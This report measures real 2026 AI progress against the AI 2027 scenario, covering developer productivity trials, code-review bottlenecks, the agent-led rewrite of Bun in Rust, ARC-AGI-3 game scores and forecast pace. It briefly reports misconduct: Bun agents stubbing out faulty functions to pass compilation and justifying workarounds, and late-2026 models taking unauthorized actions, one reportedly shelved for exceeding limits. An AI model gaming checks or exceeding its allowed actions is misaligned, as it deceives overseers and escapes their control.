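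The effect on METR's result depends on assumptions about the missing people and tasks. An online reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), starts from an overall speed-up of about 6% and raises it to 20% using assumptions chosen to give a high estimate. METR concluded that AI probably helped programmers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much more.

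### Did agents save days?

One programmer guessed that a 20-hour task took two hours with an agent. That would save more than two working days, as AI 2027 described, but the first trial showed that such guesses can be very wrong.

Epoch AI looked for large time savings in the public code of Codex. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would need, without AI, to produce each accepted pull request, which is a batch of changes that a programmer proposes to add to a project. They estimated that on a small but growing share of the days when someone contributed, that person's changes would have taken more than 24 hours without AI, or three ordinary working days.

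The estimates come from AI models, which may overrate long-winded code, and the people who build Codex presumably use it unusually well. Still, the prediction was only that this would happen "sometimes", and by 2026 it probably did. The evidence is weaker for mid-2025, the date in the scenario. Epoch AI found that such days became more common over time, so they were rarer in mid-2025.

### One company's attempt to double its output

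In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by accepted pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

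He and colleagues found little sign that developers cheated the target by splitting one change into two, though this would have been easy. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. Developers worked slightly more days, but this explains at most a fifth of the gain.

It is harder to tell how much of the doubling was due to AI, because developers chose when to start using it and the most productive ones started early. He and colleagues therefore measured how each developer's output changed after they started using AI, and compared this with the change over the same months for coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at the level of use in April 2026. A small part of this gain came when a developer first used AI, and the rest grew with use. Two stricter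 methods gave an average effect of 14% to 18% from starting to use AI, and neither result is statistically secure. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

If the factor of 1.46 is right, AI accounted for about 14 of the 44 monthly pull requests. The company was spending $856 per developer per month on Claude Code by then, so each extra pull request cost about $60, not counting the time spent reviewing it. That is cheap compared with an engineer's salary if the changes were worth making, but He and colleagues could not measure the value of the changes.

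The company had no limits on AI spending and many new projects, so he and his colleagues regard their results as an upper bound on what an average company would see. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect was not statistically significant. This may partly explain why METR's first trial found a slowdown, since its programmers worked on projects that were ten years old on average.

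### Why more code leads to little more software

Before a company can make money from a pull request, someone has to check the change, combine it with others, release a new version and persuade people to use it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how much of the gain from AI tools remains after these stages. The study used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. This kept private AI users out of the comparison group as far as possible.

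The table shows the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| What they counted | Output with AI, as a multiple of output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Part of the difference may come from how output is measured. If a team releases a new version every month, better tools might let it put more into each version without adding any releases. AI also tends to write long code, so the 17-fold rise in lines of code overstates the gain.

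Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to human bottlenecks. In their model, each stage combines the output of the stage before it with new human work. How easily one can replace the other depends on a number called the elasticity of substitution. They estimate it at 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human work on it. For a single stage in which the two count equally, a simple version of the model is

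output = (½ × C⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where C is the amount of code and H is the amount of human work that follows, both relative to their level before AI. If the amount of code doubles and human work stays the same, output rises by 21%. If the amount of code grows tenfold, output rises by 26%, and no further amount of code can raise it noticeably above that. Even with unlimited code, output can double only if human work grows by almost 60%. The equal weights are an illustration, but there is always a ceiling when the elasticity is below 1.

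Code review is one such bottleneck. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests that at least one human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The number with no human review therefore grew about ninefold.

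The company mostly relied on AI reviewers to make up the difference, increasing the share of pull requests they reviewed from about 19% to 84%. The remaining human review became more superficial. The share of pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%, while the share that a human approved without any comment stayed at about half. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance than others of similar size by the same developer.

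He et al. found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise, and developers were not unusually likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix. But these checks cover short periods and can miss security holes or code that becomes hard to maintain, so the company may have postponed some of the work until something breaks rather than removed a bottleneck.

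AI-assisted code also gets little review in open-source projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests that people wrote with AI were closed without an explicit review. Contributors who didn't own the code they were changing got these requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

Pull requests that show traces of AI may get less human review more because of who uses AI than because of the code it writes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers repositories from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. Humans reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, and typically about eight percentage points fewer of those with one. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor. The human review rate was lowest, under 30%, for a group the paper calls fleet operators, presumably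 people who run many agents at once. But humans had reviewed only about half of this group's pull requests in early 2024, before agents could have been the cause.

New software also needs users. Demirer and colleagues counted new programs on four marketplaces and found that, since mid-2025, releases had increased sharply on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store and slightly on Google Play, with little change on SourceForge, a site for mostly free software. Judging by ratings and downloads, total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four, and a growing share of new apps had hardly any users. Many of these apps may be poor, or good ones may need longer to be noticed; the data don't show which. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own use, which can be valuable with only ten users.

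### Have companies fitted agents into their work?

The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people about their organisations in May and June 2026. Its report, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), defines agents as AI systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow by themselves. Among respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organisation had taken agents beyond experiments and pilot projects in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. Among respondents from smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%.

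AI 2027's claim was about mid-2025, and McKinsey ran the earlier survey in June and July of that year. If 27% of large companies and about a fifth of smaller ones count as "many", the claim was correct for that date. By 2026, about two in ten organisations, and 31% of large ones, had reached this stage with coding agents.

The effect on profits was much weaker. In 2026, 37% of respondents said AI had contributed any amount to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes. IT Brief Australia gives the 2025 figure as 39%, which Tinkoff and colleagues treat as essentially the same. This measure covers every use of AI, including chatbots, so it can't isolate what agents contributed. It also ignores the size of the contribution, so a company whose gain grew from 1% of earnings to 4% would leave the share unchanged. But only about 6% of respondents attributed at least 5% of earnings to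 AI and called its value significant, the same as in 2025.

Individual workers were far more positive, and 80% said that AI had improved their own productivity. Some of them may be mistaken, since METR's programmers had said much the same while AI was slowing them down. Others may be right, but their employer may not earn any more as a result. If an agent saves an accountant an hour a day, the company still pays the same salary. It gains financially only if the accountant uses the hour for something valuable or the company needs fewer accountants.

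So far, few companies have cut staff because of AI. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had. Another 39% expected cuts in the year ahead, though that forecast may also prove too high.

Some companies save money by building software themselves. Thirty-two percent of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could make its own with coding agents. This avoids a licence fee, but the company has to maintain the program, which may reduce the saving.

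Tinkoff and colleagues think companies gain more if they reorganise their work around AI. Nearly three quarters of the most successful 6% of companies had fundamentally redesigned workflows, compared with a quarter of the others. The survey can't show that the redesign caused the profits, since companies that already earn money from AI have more reason to reorganise. But the explanation fits what happened with pull requests, where faster coding was worth less while people still had to check everything in the old way. It is also close to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that organisations change more slowly than AI models do.

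### Did AI speed up AI research by half?

The scenario's later chapters depend on AI speeding up AI research. In the scenario, OpenBrain's algorithmic progress is 50% faster in early 2026, and the AI Futures Project puts the scenario's software research at 1.9 times normal speed by the end of that year.

The closest evidence from the start of 2026 is a survey of Anthropic's technical staff, whose median estimate was that AI had doubled their coding speed. Even if they were right, research as a whole would have sped up by less. A researcher who spends half their time coding and starts coding twice as fast would finish the same work in 75% of the time, which is 1.33 times as fast. To work 1.5 times as fast, they would have to have been spending two thirds of their time coding. Experiments also need computing power, and a researcher who writes the code for one in an hour may still wait days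 for the result.

The AI Futures Project therefore judged in early 2026 that this part of the forecast was behind schedule. Partly because of METR's first trial, it had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. Its estimates for the end of 2025 were about what it had originally assumed for the start of the scenario, which would put real research roughly eight months behind. These estimates rest on very little data. A reader of the project's blog pointed out that individual reports of the speed-up from one Claude model ranged from 30% to 700%.

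A few months later, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, reached a much higher figure. He started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He assumed a line of code was still worth as much as before and applied standard economic models of how coding combines with other work. All his models implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled the total output of a researcher at Anthropic. He notes that others at METR disagree with him and that his mathematics was checked by Claude but not by a second person.

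The assumption that lines of code measure research progress is weak. In Demirer and colleagues' data, a 17-fold increase in lines came with 30% more releases. Anthropic's 45-fold figure for the third quarter of 2026 shows the same problem. It may count code differently from the eightfold figure, but if lines were a good measure, Anthropic's research would have sped up several times over in about three months.

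In another METR survey, with a result between these extremes, technical workers said in early 2026 that AI made their work 1.6 to 2.1 times as valuable, according to *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers* from VibecodedThis. This is again a self-report, and it measures value rather than speed. A person can use AI to take on better projects without finishing any of them sooner.

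A 50% speed-up at a leading laboratory in early 2026 is therefore possible, but the evidence for it is workers' own estimates and counts of code, both of which tend to overstate the gain. Kwa's figure of more than two would also fit a smaller gain in algorithmic progress, because it measures researchers' output, not the speed of their experiments.

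## Were the AIs of 2026 like the scenario's Agent-1?

Agent-1, the fictional early-2026 model in AI 2027, is fast at well-specified coding, bad at unfamiliar video games and useful when closely managed. The best real models fitted this description in May 2026. By September, the weakness at games was mostly gone.

### A year of programming in 11 days

Bun is a program that developers use to run and test JavaScript code. It has over 22 million downloads a month, and Claude Code runs on it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated the whole program from the programming language Zig into Rust. The original had 535,496 lines of Zig, in which programmers must release memory by hand. If they forget, the program leaks memory, and if they release it twice, the program can crash. Rust's compiler, which turns code into a working program, rejects many of these mistakes.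 Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, thought a translation by hand would take three engineers about a year, during which they couldn't fix bugs or add features.

In May 2026 he had Claude do it in 11 days, mostly with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. He set up about 50 workflows, each of which repeated one kind of job until it was finished:

1. Sumner and Claude spent three hours working out how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote down the result as a guide.
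2. Agents tried the guide on three files and then translated all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth applied the corrections.
3. Agents worked through about 16,000 errors that the Rust compiler reported.
4. Agents ran Bun's existing tests and repaired the code until every test passed on all six supported platforms.

At the busiest times, 64 agents worked at once and produced about 1,300 lines of code a minute. The job was unusually well specified, because the old code showed exactly what the new code should do. Bun's tests, which make more than a million checks, are written in a third language, so they work on either version. Redwood Research expected agents to manage easily checked tasks like this even when they would take people years.

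The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices, or 31 cents per line of the original. That is probably less than three engineers earn in a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and nobody can test his estimate of how long people would have taken. But the Rust version is in public use. Sumner reports that Claude Code has run on it since June, and Willison (2026) found a then-unreleased version of Bun in his copy of Claude Code, which supports Sumner's report.

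The translation introduced 19 known faults, which Sumner's team has fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Rust leaves certain internal checks out of the finished product, and one of those checks contained a step that Bun needed. The step ran during testing but was missing from the version users received.

### What the manager had to do

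The agents in Sumner's account were often scatterbrained. About two minutes into the full translation, several agents that shared a folder began to undo each other's work, until Sumner banned the commands responsible. When he later asked for code that would compile, agents removed some errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty placeholders. They also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

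Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and correcting their instructions, and he avoided repairing the code by hand. This is very close to the "careful management" that AI 2027 described, except that he divided a year's work into small pieces instead of a day's. In the scenario, people who can manage teams of AIs do very well in late 2026, and each OpenBrain researcher effectively becomes such a manager in January 2027, with Agent-1's successor. The Bun project was ahead of both dates, though Sumner called it the "bleeding edge" of what was possible.

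Agents needed more help with most jobs, which don't come with a finished example and a million checks. OpenAI found in 2026 that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. That figure leaves out the tasks the agents failed, so without help they would have completed fewer than half of all tasks of that length.

Agents did worse when someone had to judge whether the work was worth doing. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) describes two case studies in which agents did the engineering for a research project and wrote a paper. The original researchers rejected both papers. Two papers are a very small sample, but the result makes sense, because an agent can check a translated program by running tests but has no similar way to check whether its experiment answers an interesting question.

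Experts described a similar weakness in Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's most powerful model of November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes Anthropic's report on a biology exercise. In one part, 13 of the 16 participants thought they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model. But the model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and treated small variations on existing work as new ideas. Like Agent-1, it had broad knowledge but still needed an expert to check its judgement.

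Anthropic claims that Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, can also take over much of the management. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, one engineer asked it for a prototype operating system. Starting from an empty folder, the model coordinated more than 1,000 other agents for eight days. The operating system starts up on a laptop and has windows, a login screen and permanent file storage. If this account is complete, the model divided up the work itself, whereas Agent-1 needed a person to do that. But Anthropic chose the example to promote a product, and a prototype doesn't have to be as dependable as a program with millions of users.

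### Could they play a game they had never seen?

The best test of Agent-1's weakness at unfamiliar games is a set of small puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests for AI, released in March 2026. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a player who sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. There are no instructions, and the foundation tells an AI model only that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. In one game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, the player has to work out from the shapes on the grid what the keys do, how the guards behave and what counts as winning.

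Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. People can solve most of the games in a few minutes. To score a model on a level, the foundation divides a human baseline number of moves by the number the model needed, then squares the result. A model that takes twice as many moves as the baseline therefore gets 25% for the level. ARC Prize now describes the baseline as the median among players who completed the level. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth a fifteenth of the total and the last is worth a third.

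A model that finished only the first level of every five-level game, in three times as many moves as the baseline, would score about 0.7%. The best model in March scored less than that. Models have improved enormously since then:

| Date in 2026 | Best model | Score on the hidden games, standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
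| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The Opus 5 result comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The foundation had little time to test the model and ran it only at the "High" effort setting, so it might have done better with more reasoning.

### Why 99.9% is a different result

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference comes mainly from what each harness lets the model remember.

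The standard harness discards a model's private reasoning after every move. It keeps the model's notes and recent moves, so the plan behind those moves is lost unless the model wrote it down. Once the record grows too long, the harness also deletes the oldest moves. Astra partly compensated by inventing a compact shorthand. In one game it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" to record three planned changes.

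The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses a long history instead of cutting it off. Astra scored 99.9% with it, and 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none". TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the second score is 34 points higher than Astra's score at maximum effort on the standard harness.

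TNW reports that many stories, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. This comparison mixes the effects of a better model and a better memory. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%. Memory alone also has a large effect. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping Sol's reasoning and condensing its old moves raised its score from 13.3% to 38.3% on the 25 public games, which are easier than the hidden ones.

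ARC Prize defended its standard method as the fairest way to compare companies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That is a good reason to use the standard scores to measure progress over time. But AI 2027 describes Agent-1 as people would use it, and OpenAI keeps the model's reasoning in ChatGPT and Codex, so the 99.9% score is closer to what a customer could expect.

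The March scores probably understated models' ability at games, for similar reasons. *DiG-bench* (2026) converted five of the public games into text, as closely as the spatial puzzles allowed. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the hidden games, cleared every level of all five text versions. Much of its difficulty may therefore have been with reading the grid.

The foundation's own trials suggest otherwise. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a version of one game with a harness that researchers had built for a few of the public games, so it could evidently read that grid. It scored zero on another game with or without the harness. The models of spring 2026 could beat some unfamiliar games if a person gave them the right method, but they couldn't reliably find one themselves.

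By July, a more general method worked on nearly all the public games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan their moves. They reported a score of about 99% with Claude models, but they used a second model to rerun the games that went badly and kept the better score for each. ARC Prize has not verified the result.

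### When did the weakness at games disappear?

AI 2027 describes Agent-1 as bad at unfamiliar games, but this stopped being true of the best models in September 2026. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. Astra scored 62.7% on the harder hidden games with the less helpful harness. With the Provider Adapter, it beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and needed about half as many moves on average.

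The weakness was already fading in July. OpenAI reported in its post that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomized challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial game that came out after the model's training data ended. This test is closer to the scenario's wording than a set of puzzles, but it is a single success, and the model's training data probably included a lot about the first Slay the Spire.

Astra's run with the standard harness cost about $26,000 for 55 hidden games, or roughly $475 per game. The foundation had paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

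It is also hard to know how unfamiliar the games were. The foundation believes that companies' models had been trained on large amounts of material resembling its two earlier tests, whether or not the companies intended this. Gemini 3, for example, correctly used the earlier tests' color code without being told it. A company could also generate thousands of imitation games and train a model on them. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI did this with Astra, although the hidden games are deliberately different from the public ones.

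AI 2027 predicted more broadly that Agent-1 would be bad at "even simple long-horizon tasks", and used games as an example. The ARC games are short and have fixed rules, so beating them doesn't show that a model can keep track of an office job for an afternoon. Claude Opus 5, which held the ARC record in July, still failed to finish more than half of the longer computer tasks in OSWorld 2.0. Long, messy tasks therefore remained difficult for longer than games did.

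### Hacking and AI research

AI 2027 also forecast Agent-1's scores on Cybench and RE-Bench. Cybench consists of tasks from professional hacking competitions, in which the player must find and exploit a weakness in a program. RE-Bench has seven open-ended problems in AI engineering, such as making code run faster on an AI chip. A score of 0 on RE-Bench means the model did not improve the code it started with, and a score of 1 means it matched a solution by human experts.

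| Test | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Agent-1, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 35% | 82% | 85% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.13 | 1.3 |

The real scores come from Epoch AI's review of the AI Digest's forecasting survey. If scores on both benchmarks had kept rising at their 2025 pace, Cybench would have reached 85% in January 2026 and RE-Bench 1.3 around the end of April. Both dates fall within the scenario's "early 2026". Progress on Cybench may have slowed, though, because few unsolved tasks remained.

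The Cybench forecast was impressive for April 2025. The median survey participant expected a score of only 62% by the end of that year. Some participants thought AI companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny.

The RE-Bench figure is less certain. It comes from Gemini 3 Pro, which attempted only five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better. A score above 1 also doesn't mean a model could replace a researcher. RE-Bench problems are tidy and give quick feedback, while real AI research involves many simultaneous tasks and millions of lines of code. A model can therefore do better than the experts on RE-Bench and still write the kind of paper that the reviewers in Kirgis et al. rejected.

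### Which model was most like Agent-1?

Claude Opus 4.7, in May 2026, is the closest match to Agent-1. With the Pointer Agent harness, it passed the 80% that AI 2027 had forecast for Agent-1 on OSWorld, a test of computer use. Like Agent-1, it was still bad at unfamiliar games, since no model's verified ARC score reached 8% until July. Claude Opus 4.6 fits the scenario's date better and was even worse at the games, but no agent reached 80% on OSWorld until April.

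No real model fits exactly, partly because AI 2027 gave all of Agent-1's abilities to one model from one company. The best example of fast coding in May came from an early version of Fable 5, which the public couldn't yet use. H Company's specialist model, Holo3, was the first agent to reach 80% on OSWorld-Verified. The record on the ARC games passed from Anthropic to OpenAI, back to Anthropic and then to OpenAI again within six months.

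By late 2026, models were still uneven, but their unevenness was harder to describe than Agent-1's. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published on One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick describes how Fable 5.2 turned a small USB keyboard into a game console from a single request. When he asked it to start a business, it compared 22 ideas and read public records from 201 local governments to produce the first issues of a newsletter for equipment sellers. He still found areas where it was far worse than people, but he no longer thought simple errors were the main problem.

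Agent-1 also misbehaves less seriously than the real models did. It often flatters researchers and lies in a few rigged demonstrations, but OpenBrain can release it, whereas OpenAI reportedly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for exceeding its limits. AI 2027 portrays Agent-1 as a forgetful employee who is eager to please, but some of the most capable models of late 2026 were more likely to take unauthorized actions to finish a job.

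OpenBrain also keeps improving Agent-1, and by January 2027 the latest version could double the pace of algorithmic progress. Mowshowitz reports that METR estimated in November 2026 that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate refers to an internal model, and METR's measure may differ from the scenario's. If the estimate is roughly right, Anthropic's best unreleased model in November was about as useful for research as the last version of Agent-1. Public models had already overcome the early version's weakness at games.

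## Did AI 2027 get the pace right?

AI 2027 predicted a somewhat faster pace than the actual one. In February 2026 its authors estimated that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in August they raised this to between 70% and 90%. The February figure is based mostly on computing power, money and coding, so it is a poor guide to the pace of personal agents.

### The pace multiplier

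The AI Futures Project graded the scenario using a pace multiplier, which is the speed of real progress divided by the speed in the scenario. A multiplier of 1 means real progress is as fast as in the scenario. At 0.5, a change that takes one year in the scenario takes two in reality.

The project graded 15 numerical predictions, seven of them about computing power. The plain average gives a multiplier of 0.75, and the median is 0.84. The project preferred to average by category, which counts the seven computing power predictions as one and lowers the result to between 0.58 and 0.66. It preferred this method because it thought the greatest uncertainty was how capable an AI becomes with a given amount of computing power, which tests of capability measure more directly.

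The authors also used the multiplier to adjust their later chapters. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the speed, the 21 months from April 2025 to January 2027 become 32, and the process runs from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors then pushed these dates back by up to another year because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

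The project's discussion of the numerical results covers a coding test, the length of coding tasks, revenue, company valuations, computing power and the speed of AI research. None of these measures how many people use a personal agent or how often one completes an errand successfully. For personal agents, the authors relied on their own reading of events, and judged most such descriptive claims to be on pace.

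### One forecast, several speeds

The multiplier for a single test depends heavily on the method. AI 2027 predicted that SWE-bench Verified scores would rise from 72% to 85% by the end of August 2025, but the best agent reached 74.5%. That is a gain of 2.5 percentage points out of the predicted 13, or a multiplier of 0.19.

Four months later, on 31 December, the multiplier was twice as high, at 0.38. The record was then 80.9%, which the scenario reaches after 103 days on a straight line from 72% to 85%, while 272 days had passed since publication. Another method is to compare the predicted and actual dates on which an agent reaches 85%. AI 2027 had allowed 150 days, but the record was still about 81% in late February 2026, after more than 320 days, so the multiplier by that method is below 0.5. All these figures use the authors' starting score of 72%, and a lower starting score would make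 agents look faster.

Results on OSWorld, a test of computer use, are more favorable. The table counts days from AI 2027's publication on 3 April 2025. It includes two multipliers because AI 2027 set its forecasts for periods of several months, and the days can be counted to the middle or the end of each period.

| OSWorld score | Days it took | Multiplier, to the end of the period | Multiplier, to the middle |
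|---|---|---|---|
| 65%, ten attempts per task | 184 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| 65%, one attempt | 252 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 80%, one attempt | 382 | 1.03 | 0.87 |

The end of the period is probably the fairer choice because it is what the team meant, although a co-author accepted that the middle was a natural reading.

An early delay can also be a poor predictor of later ones. In July 2025, *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* suggested that the first two test scores might take twice as long as predicted, and that the whole timeline might stretch in proportion. On OSWorld, that would have put the 80% score in May 2027, but an agent reached it 13 months earlier. The post had warned that its analysis was speculative, that one delayed product release could change the result, and that its data might have come from a low point between major releases. The co-author agreed that the scores were a reason to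 expect slightly longer timelines, but thought the post made too much of a few early results.

AI 2027's forecasters had trouble establishing what pace they had predicted. They found that METR's 80% time horizon, the length of coding task that a model completes four times in five, was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of their April 2025 model in which coding is fully automated by March 2027. But the graph published with the scenario contained an error and showed a steeper curve, and the time horizon was growing at 0.66 times the pace of that curve.

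### What the average leaves out

Steve Newman examined the grading a few months later in "Is AI 2027 coming true?", on his blog Second Thoughts. He argued that the most important part of the forecast was how much AI speeds up its own development, and that the authors had scored this at only 17% of the predicted pace. In his view, the 65% came mainly from measures such as test scores and data centers, which have little to do with what AI can do in the real world.

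Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the 17% was misleadingly low because they had changed their minds about the starting point. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the scenario had AI speeding up research by 30% at first and by 60% some months later, but they now think the true figures were 10% and 35%. The speedup would have grown by 25 percentage points instead of the predicted 30, which is 83% of the predicted pace. Subtracting the old starting figure of 30% from the new result of 35% would instead show growth of only five points, or 17% of the predicted pace. Newman added two corrections to his post.

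The authors also thought that he gave too little weight to revenue, which depends directly on whether customers find AI useful. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, slightly more than the $18 billion they had predicted, and AI companies' revenue then moved further ahead of the scenario's projections. Lifland argued that this growth should count for more than anecdotes about businesses struggling to fit AI into their work.

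Newman answered that the revenue was "crazy high" for such a young technology but "crazy low" for models as capable as their test scores implied. He took the difference as a sign that AI still had weaknesses the tests didn't capture, or that businesses found it hard to put to use. Personal agents fit his argument well. By autumn 2026 the best agents could do more than 80% of the tasks on OSWorld-Verified, yet hardly anyone ordered dinner through them. Coding agents fit the authors' argument better, because businesses were spending billions of dollars on them.

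### Why the estimate rose in 2026

The range of 70–90% comes from an August re-evaluation by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

Some predictions that had lagged in February had caught up by then. Lifland had scored company valuations at 44% of the predicted pace, but by spring he considered them about on trend, since the leading companies were approaching the $1 trillion that AI 2027 predicted for April 2026. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that coding agents had also improved faster than they expected. Results for newer models persuaded Kokotajlo that METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5, which means it grows eightfold in a year rather than about four and a half times. The update also cites the growth of Claude Code's revenue.

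By August they had begun to rely on estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. In Anthropic's surveys of its employees, the reported speed-up rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. Kokotajlo estimated a speed-up of only 2 times. He thought the employees were probably exaggerating, though this would explain the rise only if their exaggeration had grown. METR's first trial showed that programmers can believe AI is saving them time while it slows them down.

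The biggest revision came in November. METR had estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used these figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level AI 2027 doesn't reach until five months later. Judged by that date, progress was running at about 1.25 times the scenario's pace.

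In February, the authors scored AI's effect on AI research as the slowest part of their forecast, but in November they scored it as ahead of schedule. The two assessments measure slightly different things, and METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up at Anthropic between 1.3 and 3 times. In August, even the author with the most aggressive model had put the chance of a 1.7-times speed-up by November below 4%. Such a large surprise may mean that progress suddenly accelerated or that METR's estimate is too high. The estimate covers only research inside one company, so it is not evidence that agents for errands were ahead of schedule.

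### Were the claims about agents too easy?

AI 2027 described agents that would arrive only a few months after it was published. A public tracker scored it 100% in the summer of 2025, but *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* objected that the claims the tracker had counted were "obvious", "very general" or already true at publication.

The objection is fair for the claims about prices, web searches, confirmations and bungled tasks. A forecaster who expected nothing to change between April and August 2025 would also have got those right.

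The test scores separate the two forecasts better:

| Test | No change | AI 2027 | Best score by the end of August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 38% | 65% | 60.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 72% | 85% | 74.5% |

AI 2027 was closer than the no-change forecast on OSWorld, missing by about 4 points rather than 23, although the 60.8% score comes from the corrected edition of the test. The no-change forecast was closer on SWE-bench Verified, where it missed by 2.5 points and AI 2027 by 10.5. AI 2027 did better on coding agents as products, since Claude Code's annualized revenue more than doubled between July and September 2025.

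AI 2027 predicted that assistants would "struggle to get widespread usage." Someone expecting no change would have predicted the same, but the prediction would have been wrong within months if ChatGPT agent had kept growing after its launch. Its usage reportedly fell to fewer than 1 million weekly users.

Soon after AI 2027 came out, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, accepted its passage on stumbling agents. "Let's give them this one," he wrote in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, though he doubted that any of his readers would trust an existing agent to act for them unmonitored. He objected to the scenario's next step, in which OpenBrain has a model that is great at helping with AI research by the end of 2025. He thought it very unlikely that companies would fix agents' errors in six months, and cited driverless cars and Google Duplex, a telephone assistant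 announced in 2018, as technologies that had taken much longer than promised.

Marcus was right that agents would still make many errors at the end of 2025. But AI 2027 didn't predict that companies would have fixed this, since its Agent-1 still needs careful management in 2026. Marcus also expected systems like Agent-1 to remain "just a demo, still being debugged" for years. He was wrong about coding, where Claude Code was earning more than $1 billion a year by December 2025 and agents translated all of Bun into another programming language five months later. His forecast was closer for personal agents, which were real products by then but still needed supervision.

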